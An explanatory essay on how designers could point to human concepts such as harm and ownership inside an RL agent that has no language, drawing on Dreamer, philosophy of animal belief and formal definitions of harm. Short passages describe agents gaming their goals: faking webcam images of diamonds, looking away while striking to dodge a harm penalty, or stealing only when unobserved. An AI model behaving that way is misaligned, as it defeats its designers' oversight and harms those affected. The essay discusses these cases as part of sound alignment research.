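# Referring to human concepts in an agent that has no language

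## An agent without words and the task of pointing to a concept

Reinforcement learning trains computer programs by trial and error. The program, called an agent, observes an environment, acts in it, and receives a number, called the reward, according to rules its designers have set. Over many attempts, it comes to favour the actions that bring more reward. The environment is often a simulation, because a simulation takes few resources to run and the agent's mistakes do no real damage there. Such an agent may never encounter a word of any human language, but it can still learn a great deal about its environment, such as which things fall, what it can eat, and which of its neighbours fight back when attacked.

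A non-linguistic agent is one trained only on observations, actions and rewards. Its designers may want it to respect distinctions that people draw, such as the one between harming someone and bumping into them, but they cannot tell it to. If the agent has learned anything that corresponds to harm, it is a pattern somewhere in a long list of unlabelled numbers. If it has not, the designers must get it to learn this. A concept here is a way of sorting situations that its holder can apply to new cases and use in deciding, even without a name for it.

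### A village and its learner

In a hypothetical simulated village, agents gather food, make tools, lend tools or give them away, and fight. An agent that is struck down disappears for 30 seconds. One agent, the learner, sees the village from its own position. It can walk, grab objects, hand them over and strike, and it gets reward for the food it eats. It has never seen text. Its designers want it not to harm the other villagers or take their belongings.

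The simulator records nothing that matches either wish. Losing 30 seconds is not death, and may or may not be what the designers mean by harm. A villager makes the same movement with the same axe whether lending it or giving it away.

### What goes on inside

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent called Dreamer that has all the parts the village learner would need. It consists of three neural networks, which are large functions whose adjustable numbers change during training.

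The world model predicts what will happen, including the effects of the agent's actions. At each moment it compresses the incoming image into a short code *c* and computes a memory *m* from the previous memory, the previous code and the last action. Together, the memory and code form the internal state *z* = (*m*, *c*), a list of numbers that encodes the agent's picture of its situation. The world model uses *z* to reconstruct the current image and to predict the reward and whether the episode will continue. It also predicts the next code from the memory alone, before the next image arrives. Training reduces the errors in the reconstruction and the predictions.

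A second network, the critic, supplies the value estimate, a forecast of how much reward will follow from a given internal state. Later rewards count for less. If *r*₀, *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on are the rewards to come, the critic estimates

*R* = *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …, with γ = 0.997,

so a meal about 230 steps away counts half as much as a meal now. The remaining network, the actor, is the policy: it takes the internal state and selects an action.

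Dreamer's actor and critic learn from imagined experience. The world model starts from a remembered moment, the actor proposes an action, and the world model predicts the next state. This repeats for 16 steps, and the critic estimates the rewards that would come after them. The village learner could practise snatching an axe a thousand times this way in imagination.

During training, *z* comes to hold whatever information helps with prediction. If villagers chase anyone who takes their axe, a learner that tracks who owns each axe will predict the next minute better than one that doesn't, so training will push it towards tracking ownership. If nobody in the village ever reacts to theft, that push is missing. Training doesn't label any part of *z* in either case.

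### What a word would have given

A language model is a network trained to predict text, including an enormous number of sentences in which people used the word "steal". Its designers can put the word into an instruction, ask the model whether some act counts as stealing, and compare the answer with their own. The instruction also enters the network that produces the behaviour, because, as the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out, the policy and the world model are the same model in a language model.

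The word gives designers a way to refer to the concept, but it doesn't guarantee that the model's concept matches theirs. The model may sort odd cases differently, or it may classify an act correctly when asked and then do it anyway. Still, the word provides a decent first candidate with no extra work and an easy way to check it, while the village designers start with neither.

### The task stated exactly

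Let *x* be a situation in the village, including the history that led to it. Let *C*(*x*) be 1 if the designers would judge that the concept applies in *x*, and 0 otherwise. For example, the concept might be that the learner is taking something another villager owns. The extension of the concept is the set of all situations where *C*(*x*) = 1. The learner has access only to *z*, the internal state that its observations of *x* have produced.

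A pointer is a function *g*(*z*) that agrees with *C*(*x*) on the situations the learner will face in future, and on which the learner's choices depend. One simple way to create the dependence is to change the reward from *r* to

*r*′ = *r* − λ*g*(*z*),

where λ is a positive number that fixes how much the offence costs. Training then steers the policy away from states where *g* equals 1.

Most of the difficulty comes from the word "future". Suppose the village had only 1,000 possible situations and the designers had judged 990 of them. Then 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different yes-or-no functions would fit every judgement so far, and only one of them would be *C*. A real simulation leaves far more than ten cases unjudged, so past agreement alone cannot settle which function the agent has acquired, and something else has to favour the right one. In an agent like Dreamer, *g* also has to work on imagined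 states that the world model generates, because the agent learns its policy from them.

The definition bundles together three demands, and an agent can meet some of them while failing the rest.

The information must be present. If two situations differ in *C*, the internal states they produce must differ as well. A learner whose memory drops the fact that Ana made the axe and only lent it to Ben cannot tell Ben's borrowed axe from Ben's own, and no clever reading of *z* will put the fact back. (Some of this is nobody's fault. If the loan took place behind a hut, out of the learner's sight, the most anyone can ask is agreement as far as the evidence allows.)

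Even if *z* contains the full history of every axe, the designers must still pick out the right function of that information. They might train a probe, a small classifier that reads a chosen concept off the internal state, and the probe might learn "another villager is standing next to this axe". That rule scores very well in a village where owners stay close to their tools. It is a proxy, a simple signal that goes along with the concept in familiar conditions but isn't the same thing. To expose it, the designers need a contrast case, an example on which the concept and the proxy give different answers, such as an axe lying in a field while its owner sleeps at home.

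Finally, decisions must use the result. A learner could track ownership flawlessly and use that knowledge to steal axes only when their owners are away. Finding an accurate *g* inside an agent is therefore good evidence that the information is there, but very little evidence of how the agent will behave.

### Where the question comes from

One ancestor of this problem is the symbol grounding problem, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named in 1990. A computer manipulates symbols according to their shapes. People can interpret the symbols, but the problem is how they could mean anything to the computer itself. Similarly, someone who looks up a word in a dictionary of a language she doesn't speak finds only more unknown words, and looking those up leads to still more. Harnad proposed grounding the symbols, which means connecting them to things through perception and action so that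 the system itself can detect, sort and handle what its symbols refer to.

The village learner does fairly well by this standard, because years of simulated grabbing and eating tie its internal variables to axes and berries. The designers are like the people with the foreign dictionary, because they can print out every number in *z* but don't know which ones concern axes.

*Ontology identification problem*, a page on the wiki Arbital, considers the designers' side of the problem. An ontology is the set of kinds, properties and relations in which an agent represents its world. The page imagines an agent whose job is to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Diamond is a good test because its definition seems precise: carbon atoms, each bonded to four other carbon atoms. The remaining difficulty is connecting that definition to the agent, and it has two sources. The designers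 may be wrong about what the world is ultimately made of, or they may know exactly what diamond is and still be unable to find it inside the agent's model.

The task would be easy if the agent represented every atom as a record containing its atomic number, which is 6 for carbon, and a list of the atoms bonded to it. The pointer could then be a one-line program that counts the 6s whose list contains exactly four 6s. Learned models do not come in this format. Arbital's example is AIXI, an idealised agent with unlimited computing power, which weighs up all the programs that could be generating what it senses. Its designers know what each program's output means, because it is a prediction of what the webcam will deliver. But they have no general rule for getting from an arbitrary program's inner workings to the number of diamonds it represents.

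An agent rewarded for webcam images of diamonds can satisfy its goal by putting pictures of diamonds in front of the webcam. The mistake is to define the goal over what the designers can read, and it is easy to make in the village too. If the designers penalise the sight of a fallen villager, the learner can avoid the penalty by looking away when it strikes.

The village is an easier case than Arbital's universe in one respect. The designers wrote its physics, so they will not later discover that axes are made of something unexpected. But simulating the village does not show them how to interpret the learner's representation of it. The simulator's code does not contain ownership, which depends on what villagers have made, lent and given, and the learner's ontology may not contain it either. If none of the agent's concepts has the same extension as the human one, a search for the right part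 of *z* will fail however carefully the designers carry it out. Even a good pointer can stop picking out the right concept if the agent later reorganises its ontology. According to Arbital, this will probably happen well before the agent discovers any new physics, because the agent will find a more efficient way to represent the same things.

### Raising agents in closed worlds

One reason to train an agent in a village without books is safety testing. In 2022, Jacob Cannell's *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* proposed that developers raise small societies of agents in sealed simulations to find out which designs produce altruists. Information flows out of the simulation but generally not in. Panels of human judges rate how an agent behaves when its choices matter to others. The agents don't know that anyone is judging them, and the scores are never used to train them, so they have no reason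 to perform for the judges. In the final test, an agent that has won power over its world can either bring all the others back by giving up its own life, or keep the power and lose the others for good.

Cannell also suggests a mechanism by which innate drives could become attached to concepts the agent learns later. But he expects his agents to grow up in human culture and learn human languages, and he relies on judges being able to follow the agents' inner monologues. Without the monologues, judges would have only the behaviour and a record of unlabelled internal states. The behaviour is evidence of whether decisions use the right concept, but only in the situations that the test designers thought to build.

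### Agents that learn from experience today

Dreamer is a working example of an agent that learns without people's data. Hafner and colleagues report that it was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft from scratch, without human demonstrations or a staged curriculum. Its successor, Dreamer 4, does use people's data. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) reports that Dreamer 4 obtains diamonds without playing the real game during training. The task takes sequences of more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Its world model learned from recordings of people playing Minecraft, 2,500 hours of them according to an updated edition of *Reinforcement Learning*, and its policy began as an imitation of recorded play. Its data therefore reflect human habits even where they contain no human sentences. That might bring its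 concepts closer to people's, though this is a guess.

David Silver, who led much of Google DeepMind's work on game-playing systems, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argue for going much further in this direction. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that human data is running out as a source of progress and cannot contain discoveries nobody has made yet. They say agents should instead learn from long streams of their own interaction, with rewards that come from the environment, and plan with world models. They doubt that human language is the best medium for thought, and expect a self-learning system to find better ones.

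Investors have backed this argument. Kahn (2026) reports in Fortune's *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that Silver's new London company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, and that it is committed to reaching superintelligence through reinforcement learning. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement by the venture firm Sequoia, Huang and Lin describe a planned learner with "No pre-training. No imitation." The company's investors have a stake in this plan, and outsiders have no system to examine. Sutton has cofounded Oak Lab to build agents that keep learning from their own experience, according to Sequoia Capital's podcast page *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*.

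These are bets against the prevailing approach. Most leading systems in 2026 are language models or extend one, and *Quem é David Silver*, a profile in the Brazilian newspaper Folha de Pernambuco, describes Silver as going against the industry's dominant trend. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* reports that many researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, and some at DeepMind, still think language models can achieve a lot. Developers also use reinforcement learning on language models, so learning from experience does not by itself make an agent wordless. Silver and Sutton allow for agents that talk with users and use a language model in their planning. An agent that learns without any language is therefore an extreme case, and currently a minority one.

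Silver and Sutton concede that moving away from human data and human ways of thinking may make systems harder to interpret. They also see a safety benefit, because an agent could recognise when its behaviour causes people concern or distress, and adapt. That is a sensible hope for an agent that can read a complaint, but an agent without language would first need a way to point to the concept of distress.

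## When an agent without language can be said to have a concept

The village learner cannot say how it understands an axe, so we have to judge from its behaviour and internal states whether it has the concept "tool that belongs to another". The same is true of dogs, pigeons and babies, and philosophers and psychologists have argued about those cases for decades. They disagree partly about standards, because a creature can pass an easy test for having a concept and fail a harder one. Four standards, or grades, cover most of what people have meant by having a concept.

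### Four grades

The weakest grade is sorting the training examples correctly. Suppose the designers show the learner one tool at a time and give it food for walking to a red mat if the tool belongs to another villager, and to a blue mat if it doesn't. Let *f*(*x*) be 1 when the learner walks to the red mat in situation *x* and 0 when it walks to the blue mat, and let *C*(*x*) be the right answer, as before. The learner reaches this grade if *f*(*x*) = *C*(*x*) in every situation it trained on. It could do this by memorising the right mat for each of 200 training scenes, but that would give it no way to choose a mat in a new scene.

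The next grade is sorting new examples correctly, which psychologists call transfer. It requires *f* to agree with *C* well above chance on scenes the learner has never seen. The learner can't do this from memory alone, but it might do it by using a proxy such as "tool with another villager beside it". Many rules fit the same examples, so how much a good score proves depends on which new scenes the designers pick.

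Walking to a mat is still a trick that the learner performs for food. It might do this without error and still ignore the distinction when it collects axes. The learner meets a stronger grade when it uses the distinction to choose actions, and its choices vary with what it wants. If it needs an axe and wants no trouble, it leaves Ana's alone and looks for one that nobody owns. If it wants Ana's help, it brings her lost axe back, and if it wants to steal, it waits until she is asleep. *What it means when animals have beliefs* (Ruhr-Universität Bochum, 2020) reports that the philosophers Tobias Starzak and Albert Newen put flexible use of information first among their four criteria for animal belief. If the learner is a neural network, its designers can also use probes to look for the distinction in its internal state, and alter that state to see whether the choice changes.

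The strongest grade of having a concept is being able to combine it freely with others. The philosopher Gareth Evans proposed this requirement in 1982 and called it the generality constraint. *The generality of particular thought* states that a subject who can think that *a* is *F* must also be able to think that *a* is *G* or *H*, and that *b* or *c* is *F*, across some reasonable range. With 10 villagers and 30 tools, there are 300 possible thoughts of the form "this tool belongs to that villager". The learner may have come across only 40 of them in training, but it should be capable of all 300, as well as thoughts such as "Ben wants what belongs to Ana" and "this one belongs to me". One test would be to let Ben build a boat in a village that has never had boats. If the learner's grasp of ownership is limited to axes, it will treat the boat as free to take.

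Philosophers disagree about how freely a thinker must be able to combine concepts. *The generality of particular thought* defends only a weak version of the constraint. Camp, a philosopher of language, thinks it should be fully general, so that a competent thinker can grasp even the thought that Caesar is a prime number. The weak version is enough for the village designers, because it doesn't matter for their purposes whether the learner can imagine a berry owning a hut.

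An agent can use a concept and combine it freely with others even when it is the wrong concept. A learner might sort tools by whether their last user is nearby, plan around that distinction, and extend it to boats. It would then have a concept in a fairly demanding sense, but not the concept of ownership. Only agreement with human judgements on new cases is evidence of whether the concept is ours. Free combination helps indirectly, because a learner that has the right concept and can recombine it has some chance of judging correctly who owns a boat.

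### Davidson's argument that thought requires language

Donald Davidson argued in "Thought and Talk" (1975) and "Rational Animals" (1982) that a creature without language has no thoughts at all. By thoughts he meant propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing, hoping or fearing that something is the case. Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers* (2015), reconstructs his main argument in three premises:

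1. Anything that has propositional attitudes has beliefs.
2. Anything that has beliefs has the concept of a belief.
3. Anything that has the concept of a belief has language.

It follows that anything with propositional attitudes has language. The first premise is fairly easy to accept, since it is hard to see how a creature could hope or fear without believing anything.

Davidson based his case for the second premise on the possibility of error. He held that a believer must have the concept of objective truth, which Roskies reads as an understanding that the world can differ from how one takes it to be. He treated surprise as evidence of this understanding, because he thought that being surprised means noticing that one's belief was wrong. For the third premise he relied on what he called triangulation, in which two speakers respond to the same object and to each other, and each learns from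 this that the object is part of a world they share.

Roskies replies that at least one premise fails on each reading of "the concept of a belief". Psychologists often use a strong sense, in which a child has the concept once she can attribute to someone else a belief she knows to be false. Children pass the standard tests for this at about four. But children of two and three already say things like "I think the ball is under the bed", and it would be odd to deny that they believe anything, so the second premise fails. Some researchers think infants pass suitably designed tests before they can speak. If they are right, the third premise fails instead.

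On the weaker reading, the concept of a belief is only the understanding that things may not be as they seem. Roskies applies Davidson's own criterion, surprise, to this reading. In an experiment by the psychologist Karen Wynn, five-month-old infants watched two toys go behind a screen, one after the other. When the screen came down, they looked longer if there was one toy than if there were two. Other studies of this kind have found similar reactions, which suggests that surprise does not depend on language.

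The looking times are weaker evidence than Roskies takes them to be. The designers of an agent like Dreamer can compute the gap between prediction and observation, so they could easily build an agent that looks longer at whatever produced a large gap. It would behave like Wynn's infants without having to represent the earlier prediction as a mistake. A defender of Davidson can therefore say that he meant surprise in a fuller sense, but then has to explain why that sense requires language. Triangulation doesn't seem to explain it. Roskies points out that two creatures could triangulate on an object by acting on it together, without speech, and that each would already have to see the other as part of an external world.

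Even if Davidson were right and the learner had no beliefs, something inside it would still send it to the red mat, and the designers could make a penalty depend on that.

### Fido and the bone

Davidson also had a smaller argument, about a dog that chases a cat up a maple tree. Nothing about the dog settles whether it thinks the cat went up the tree or up the maple, and Davidson concluded that the dog has no thought with a definite content. Roskies objects that even if thoughts and sentences both have definite contents, it doesn't follow that only sentences can have them.

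*Do Animals Have Beliefs?* (Stich, 1979) develops the difficulty much further. Fido, a dog, sees his master bury a meaty bone in the yard, then goes out and digs there. The natural explanation is that he believes there is a bone there and wants it. People explain one another's behaviour this way, and Stich thinks it would be remarkable if the explanation worked for humans but not for dogs.

But Fido understands little about bones. He has no idea what they do in a body. He would take no interest in the tiny bones of the middle ear or in a blue whale's collar bone, and a plastic bone covered in flavoured soy protein would fool him. If a person were this ignorant and could not learn better, nobody would say that the person had beliefs about bones. The same argument applies to meat, yards and burying, and repeating it soon leaves nothing that Fido could believe.

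The philosopher David Armstrong argued that when people say a dog believes his master is at the door, they use their own words to pick out the master and the door. They claim only that the dog has concepts of its own that apply to the same things, or nearly the same things. Armstrong thought psychologists might need generations to find out what those concepts are, but he saw no obstacle in principle.

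Stich answers by supposing that the psychologists have succeeded. They have a complete list of properties *P*₁, *P*₂, …, *P*ₙ, covering shape, surface, hardness and the chemistry of smell, and Fido shows his bone-recognising behaviour when and only when an object has them all. They therefore know the exact extension of his concept. It would still be wrong to say that Fido believes there is a bone in front of him. It would be even worse to say that he believes there is an object with properties *P*₁ to *P*ₙ in front of him, because only someone who knew geometry and organic chemistry could believe that. In Stich's view, people can put a belief into words only if its holder shares a broad network of related beliefs with them. More research on Fido wouldn't let us put his beliefs into words, because he doesn't share that network with us.

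This is a serious problem for translation, but a pointer doesn't need a translation. The village designers would welcome a list like *P*₁ to *P*ₙ for the learner's treatment of axes, because they could compare it with their own judgements case by case. The soy protein should worry them, because Fido's concept covers things that are not bones and leaves out things that are, and a penalty attached to it would go wrong in both cases. The missing network of beliefs matters too, since knowing what bones do in a body lets a person reject a plastic one. A learner that doesn't know that lending an axe doesn't change who owns it will probably make similar mistakes about borrowed tools.

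### A difference of format

The philosopher Jacob Beck thinks that animals have definite thoughts but that people cannot say what those thoughts are. In *Why We Can't Say What Animals Think*, he considers four explanations: researchers may not have had enough time, animals may be hard to study because they are mute, the contents of their thoughts may be unfamiliar, or their thoughts may have a format unlike that of language. He favours the last. In *Can we really know what animals are thinking?*, Beck (2019) therefore treats the limits on knowing animals' thoughts as limits in principle, which more time alone will not remove.

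His best-developed case is the sense of quantity. Many animals, including pigeons, represent amounts much as a mercury thermometer represents temperature, with more of one thing standing for more of another. How well they can tell two amounts apart depends on the ratio between them. An animal that needs the larger amount to be at least a quarter bigger can tell 8 from 10 and 40 from 50, but not 40 from 41. "Forty-one" is therefore a bad description of any state it is in.

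Beck argued in 2012 that such states also fail the generality constraint, and so are not concepts. The animal can respond to 40 things and to 41 things, and it can judge one amount smaller than another, but it cannot combine these abilities to think that 40 is fewer than 41. *Counting-Ish Creatures and Conceptual Content* replies that the animal may have "numerical-ish" concepts instead. If it represents a diffuse amount, it cannot think about exactly 40, so its failure to compare 40 with 41 doesn't show that its own concepts fail to combine.

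The same thing could happen with ownership in the village. Instead of a yes-or-no concept, the learner might have only a quantity that rises with how strongly a villager will react if a tool moves. The designers could get a yes-or-no answer by setting a threshold, provided every owned tool scores higher than every unowned one. No threshold would work if Ana's axe scored 0.9 in her hands and 0.4 while Ben was borrowing it, and an unowned axe she was sitting on scored 0.5. The designers can therefore work around a difference in format as long as the quantity puts the cases in the right order.

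### No concept, or a concept that our words do not fit

Starzak and Newen lay out the argument from content in two premises: people are justified in ascribing beliefs to animals only if they are justified in ascribing specific beliefs, and they are not justified in ascribing specific ones. Starzak and Newen point out that Davidson uses the argument to conclude that animals have no beliefs, while Stich concludes only that nobody is entitled to say they do. Stich's version leaves open that animals have beliefs nobody can state.

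Stich points out that a future scientist may hold a theory so unlike anything known today that none of us could express it, and that it would be absurd to conclude that she believes nothing. He thinks the ordinary idea of belief combines a role in producing behaviour with a content that people can put into words, so it does not settle whether a creature has beliefs when its states have the role but not such a content. His answer to whether animals have beliefs paraphrases his young son: "A little bit they do. And a little bit they don't." Hutto (2013), in *Why believe in contentless beliefs?*, goes further, arguing that the most basic beliefs, in animals and in people, have no content that could be true or false.

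The two conclusions call for different work from the village designers. If the learner has no concept close to ownership, they have to get it to acquire one. If it has a concept that the phrase "belongs to another" describes badly, they have to find out where the concept and the phrase differ and whether the difference matters. The learner's mistakes can help them tell which case they face. A learner that has only memorised its training scenes will do no better than chance on new ones, while a learner with its own concept will make the same kind of mistake repeatedly.

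### Pigeons and monkeys looking at photographs

In 1964 the psychologists Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland tried to teach pigeons a human category by training them to peck a key only when a photograph contained people. Herrnstein, Loveland and Cable (1976) recall that the pigeons learned quickly and well, and responded correctly to pictures they had not seen before. The people in the photographs varied so much that no simple visual description seemed to cover them all.

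Later work with the same method strengthened the result. Pigeons kept making the distinction when researchers turned the pictures upside down and when they stopped giving food. The birds could also tell apart two pictures that were identical except for a person in one of them, so they could not have been relying on the background.

According to Dittrich and Adam (2010), Herrnstein and Loveland suspected that the training had taught the pigeons very little, and that the birds already had a concept of people and merely applied it to photographs. If so, the food only attached a peck to a category the birds already had. Dittrich and Adam are cautious about this because birds and mammals last had a common ancestor some 310 million years ago, their visual systems have developed separately since, and a pigeon may not see a photograph of a person as a picture of a person. Cook, Wright and Drachman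 (2013) conclude that pigeons probably reduce complex picture categories to a few visual features.

D'Amato and Van Sant (1988), in *The Person Concept in Monkeys*, trained seven capuchin monkeys to respond differently to slides with and without people. After training on between 20 and 100 examples, all seven could tell new slides apart the first time they saw them. Three of the monkeys were then tested on a different collection of slides and also did well. If sorting new examples correctly is enough to have a concept, the monkeys had the concept of a person.

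The monkeys' errors, however, suggest that they relied heavily on the colour red, and so went wrong on pictures where red appeared without people or people without red. Such a rule could still pass the transfer tests. Suppose, to use made-up figures, that 80% of the slides with people contain a patch of red, and 10% of the others do. A monkey that answers "person" whenever it sees red will be right on 80% of the slides with people and 90% of those without. If there are equally many of each, it will be right on 85% of slides it has never seen. Testing it on a second collection of slides won't reveal the rule either if red goes with people there too.

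A few dozen examples and some food can teach a learner without language to agree with people about a human category on most new cases, which is encouraging for the village designers. But researchers had to look at the monkeys' mistakes, not just their score, to see what they had learned, and could interpret those mistakes only because they had a rival rule in mind. No one tested whether the monkeys used the distinction for anything besides earning food. Pigeons and monkeys are also only loosely comparable to the designers' learner, because they bring evolved eyes and a life's experience to the task, while it has only its training.

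"Person" may also be an unusually easy category, because people have a characteristic look. Relations can be far harder. In 49 sessions, pigeons failed to learn to sort 80 pictures by whether a dot lay inside or outside a closed curve. They succeeded only after the experimenters coloured the inside bright red and then darkened it in stages to match the black surroundings, and even then they had limited success with new curves. Apes have done better with other relations. Vonk and Johnson-Ulrich (2014) describe a study in which orangutans and a gorilla matched pictures of mothers with offspring, mated pairs, siblings and social groups. Some of them also picked out new pictures of mothers with their offspring. Learners without language can therefore acquire some relational categories, at least where the pictures contain clues to the relation. Ownership often leaves no such clues, since Ana's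 axe looks the same after she gives it to Ben.

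## What the concepts of harm and ownership require

Harm and ownership both depend on simpler concepts. Understanding harm requires telling villagers from trees and a villager's good days from her bad ones, and understanding ownership requires telling a gift from a loan. The village designers therefore need to know what all these simpler concepts are, and what in the village would give the learner a reason to represent them.

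### Three ideas of harm

Philosophers have mostly explained harm in one of three ways: a person suffers harm if she is worse off than before, if she is worse off than she would otherwise have been, or if she is simply badly off. Unruh (2022), in *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, discusses problem cases for each account.

Treating harm as being worse off than before, worse off than one would otherwise have been, or badly off outright gives the wrong answer in some cases. A patient who has had a painful condition since birth is no worse off than before, but she surely suffers harm. The second idea, the most popular of the three, implies that Robin suffers harm if Batman intends to give him a set of golf clubs but tries them out and decides to keep them, although Robin has only missed a present. It also implies that Tim suffers no harm when Al breaks his nose if someone else would have broken it anyway.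 A professor with a very high IQ who takes a drug that lowers it by a few points has suffered harm but is not badly off.

Unruh proposes that someone suffers harm if her life contains things that make it go badly, or if her well-being is lower than it was before. She also distinguishes suffering harm, which is a state a person is in, from harming, which is bringing that state about. If a doctor gives a dying patient a drug that slows her decline, the patient still gets worse and so suffers harm, but the doctor doesn't harm her.

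If the designers penalised the learner whenever a villager was in a harmed state, they would also penalise it for Ben's attacks on Ana and for every bad berry season. They want the learner not to harm anyone, so they also need a way to decide who caused a bad state. Two groups of researchers published formal definitions for this purpose in 2022. Both use causal models, which are sets of variables with equations for how each depends on the others. Such a model can be used to work out what would have happened if somebody had acted differently.

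### Comparing an act with a default

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, compare what an agent did with a default action, which whoever asks about the harm has to choose. Let *y* be the actual outcome and *U* a number for how good an outcome is for the person affected. The harm is

*h* = Σ *p*(*y*′) × max(0, *U*(*y*′) − *U*(*y*)),

where *p*(*y*′) is the probability, given everything that actually happened, that the default action would have led to *y*′. Only outcomes better than the actual one add to the total.

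The main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. With either treatment, 80% of patients survive, but doctors prefer treatment 1, which never kills anyone who would have lived. If survival counts as 1, death as 0, and no treatment is the default, treatment 1 has an expected harm of 0. Treatment 2 has an expected harm of 0.1, because half of the patients it kills would have survived without it.

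Richens and colleagues then subtract the harm from the utility, so that an agent maximises *U* − λ*h*. This has the same form as the village designers' penalised reward, *r* − λ*g*(*z*). With λ = 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7.

A learner that only predicts outcomes could know exactly how often patients survive each treatment and still be unable to tell the two treatments apart. The difference lies in what would have happened to the same patients otherwise, and Richens and colleagues point out that outcome statistics alone cannot settle this. The village designers can rewind the simulation, change the learner's action, keep the same random events and see what happens to Ana, but the learner has to work it out from its world model.

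Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default level of well-being, *d*, instead of a default action. An act harms someone if two conditions hold:

1. The outcome is worse for her than *d*.
2. Some other act was possible such that doing this act rather than that one caused this outcome rather than a better one.

They call the harm strict if, in addition, the other act would not have led to something worse. Their test for causation allows some facts to be held fixed while the act changes. If we hold fixed that nobody else hit Tim, his nose would have been intact without Al's blow, so the blow caused the break and harmed him. Richens and colleagues reach the same verdict by excluding any effects of an act that come about through what other people then do.

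### Surgery, failing to help, and preventing worse

Some diseases can be cured only temporarily. After a successful operation for one of them, a patient may be sore, worse off than she was last month, and badly off by most standards, but she is still better off than she would have been without the operation. Both formal definitions give the sensible answer that the operation did not harm her. Under the definition from Richens and colleagues, the harm is zero compared with not operating. Beckers and colleagues would place her below the default of good health, but no other act would have given her a better outcome.

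Whether a rescuer has harmed someone by injuring them is less clear if a safer rescue was possible. Veronica breaks Betty's arm while pulling her out of a river. Beckers and colleagues show that whether this counts as harm depends on whether the model includes a rescue that leaves the arm intact, and on whether the default is being safe and unhurt or what Betty faced in the river. They say reasonable people can disagree about both.

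The choice of default matters even more when someone fails to help. Batman does not harm Robin by keeping the golf clubs if keeping them is the default action, or if having no clubs is Robin's default level. But if Bob has paid for clubs in advance and the shop clerk refuses to hand them over, she does harm him. Beckers and colleagues make the same point about tipping. A customer who leaves no tip harms the waiter in the United States, where the waiter depends on tips and nearly always gets one, but not in European countries where nobody expects a tip. The causal structure is the same in each case, but what someone could expect differs, and that can depend on local customs and on who has paid for what.

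In the third kind of case, a self-driving car steers into a safety fence because it would otherwise hit a stationary car. Its passenger is slightly hurt. Beckers and colleagues score this outcome as 0.5, where 1 is unhurt and 0 is badly hurt. On their definition the car harms him but does not strictly harm him, because doing nothing would have been worse. The passenger may object that the car could have alerted him and that he would have steered clear. If he is right, the model needs to include alerting him as a third possible act, and the harm becomes strict.

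Richens and colleagues use two stories to argue that no single formula captures harm. In one, Alice steals $1 from Bob just before Eve would have stolen $2. In the other, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice shoots Bob to spare him the pain. The two stories have the same variables, equations and ranking of outcomes, but intuitively Alice harms Bob only in the first. They match both intuitions by counting only the direct effect of the theft but the total effect of the shooting, because Alice fired to stop Eve from torturing Bob.

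If those intuitions are right, the designers can't match people's judgements about harm using only causal structure and the victim's welfare. In the village, the learner might shove Ana into a ditch to save her from Ben's axe, or it might not have noticed Ben and shove her to get at her berries. The causal structure and the results for Ana could be identical, and only the learner's reason for acting would differ.

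Beckers and colleagues object that choosing which effects to count, as Richens and colleagues do, leaves too much freedom to get whatever answer one wants. They add that if the standard medicine is the default action, a patient who has a terrible allergic reaction to it counts as unharmed. Richens and colleagues reply that the right default for such a question is no treatment. They also extend the golf club case to challenge Beckers and colleagues' definition. Eve means to rob Bob but wouldn't dare if he were holding a club. Alice, who owes him nothing, keeps her clubs, and Eve robs him. The default must be high enough for the robbery to count as harm, but then Alice has also harmed Bob, so not giving a present again counts as harm.

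The designers would probably find the definition of Richens and colleagues easier to use as a penalty, since they can measure *h* by rerunning the simulation. Deciding whether an act is harmful under the rival definition is intractable in general, although Beckers and colleagues expect most practical models to be small enough for the computation to be feasible. The designers still have to choose a default under either definition.

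Together, the cases show that to express harm, an ontology needs at least a subject with interests, a measure of how well that subject is doing, causation, and a baseline for comparison. An agent like Dreamer starts with very little of this, because its value estimate covers only its own reward.

### Holding, controlling and owning

"Ben has an axe" can mean at least four things. He may be holding it. He may control it, because it is in his hut and he can keep others out. The other villagers may customarily leave alone whatever he is using, so he keeps it without a fight. Or he may have a right to it, which allows him to lend it, give it away or demand it back, and obliges everyone else not to interfere. A thief can hold and control an axe, and the others will leave it alone if they fear him enough, but he has no right to it.

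Holding an axe depends only on where things are now, while control also depends on what would happen if someone else tried to take it. Customary respect depends on how the other villagers are disposed to behave. A right depends on the village's history so far, *H*, and its set of rules, *N*, so the owner of an axe is some function *F*(*H*, *N*).

Two copies of the village could have every body, hut and tool in the same place at noon, with Ben holding the same axe, and still differ in who owns it. Ben owns the axe if Ana gave it to him yesterday, but not if she lent it. Somebody will usually remember which happened, but even if Ana and Ben both forgot the loan, most people would say the axe was still hers.

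Whether an act is theft can also depend on the local rules of ownership. Suppose Ana makes an axe, puts it down and goes home to sleep, and Ben picks it up. In a village where makers own their tools until they give them away, Ben has stolen the axe, but in a village where a tool belongs to whoever is using it, he has done nothing wrong. Examples of theft from one village would therefore teach the wrong concept for the other.

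In *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), the philosopher John Searle called facts like these institutional facts. They have the form "X counts as Y in context C", and they hold because people collectively accept them. For example, certain pieces of paper count as money because people accept that they do. Searle also imagined a tribe that builds a wall around its territory. The wall crumbles into a line of stones that could no longer stop anyone, but people still treat the line as a boundary.

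Searle also argued that institutional facts require language. The stones' appearance doesn't make them a boundary, so people need some symbol to represent them as one. If he is right, villagers who have no language have no property, only habits of leaving things alone. The designers could still judge who owns what by applying their own rules to the village's history. But the learner might have little chance of picking up those rules from the villagers, who wouldn't be following them.

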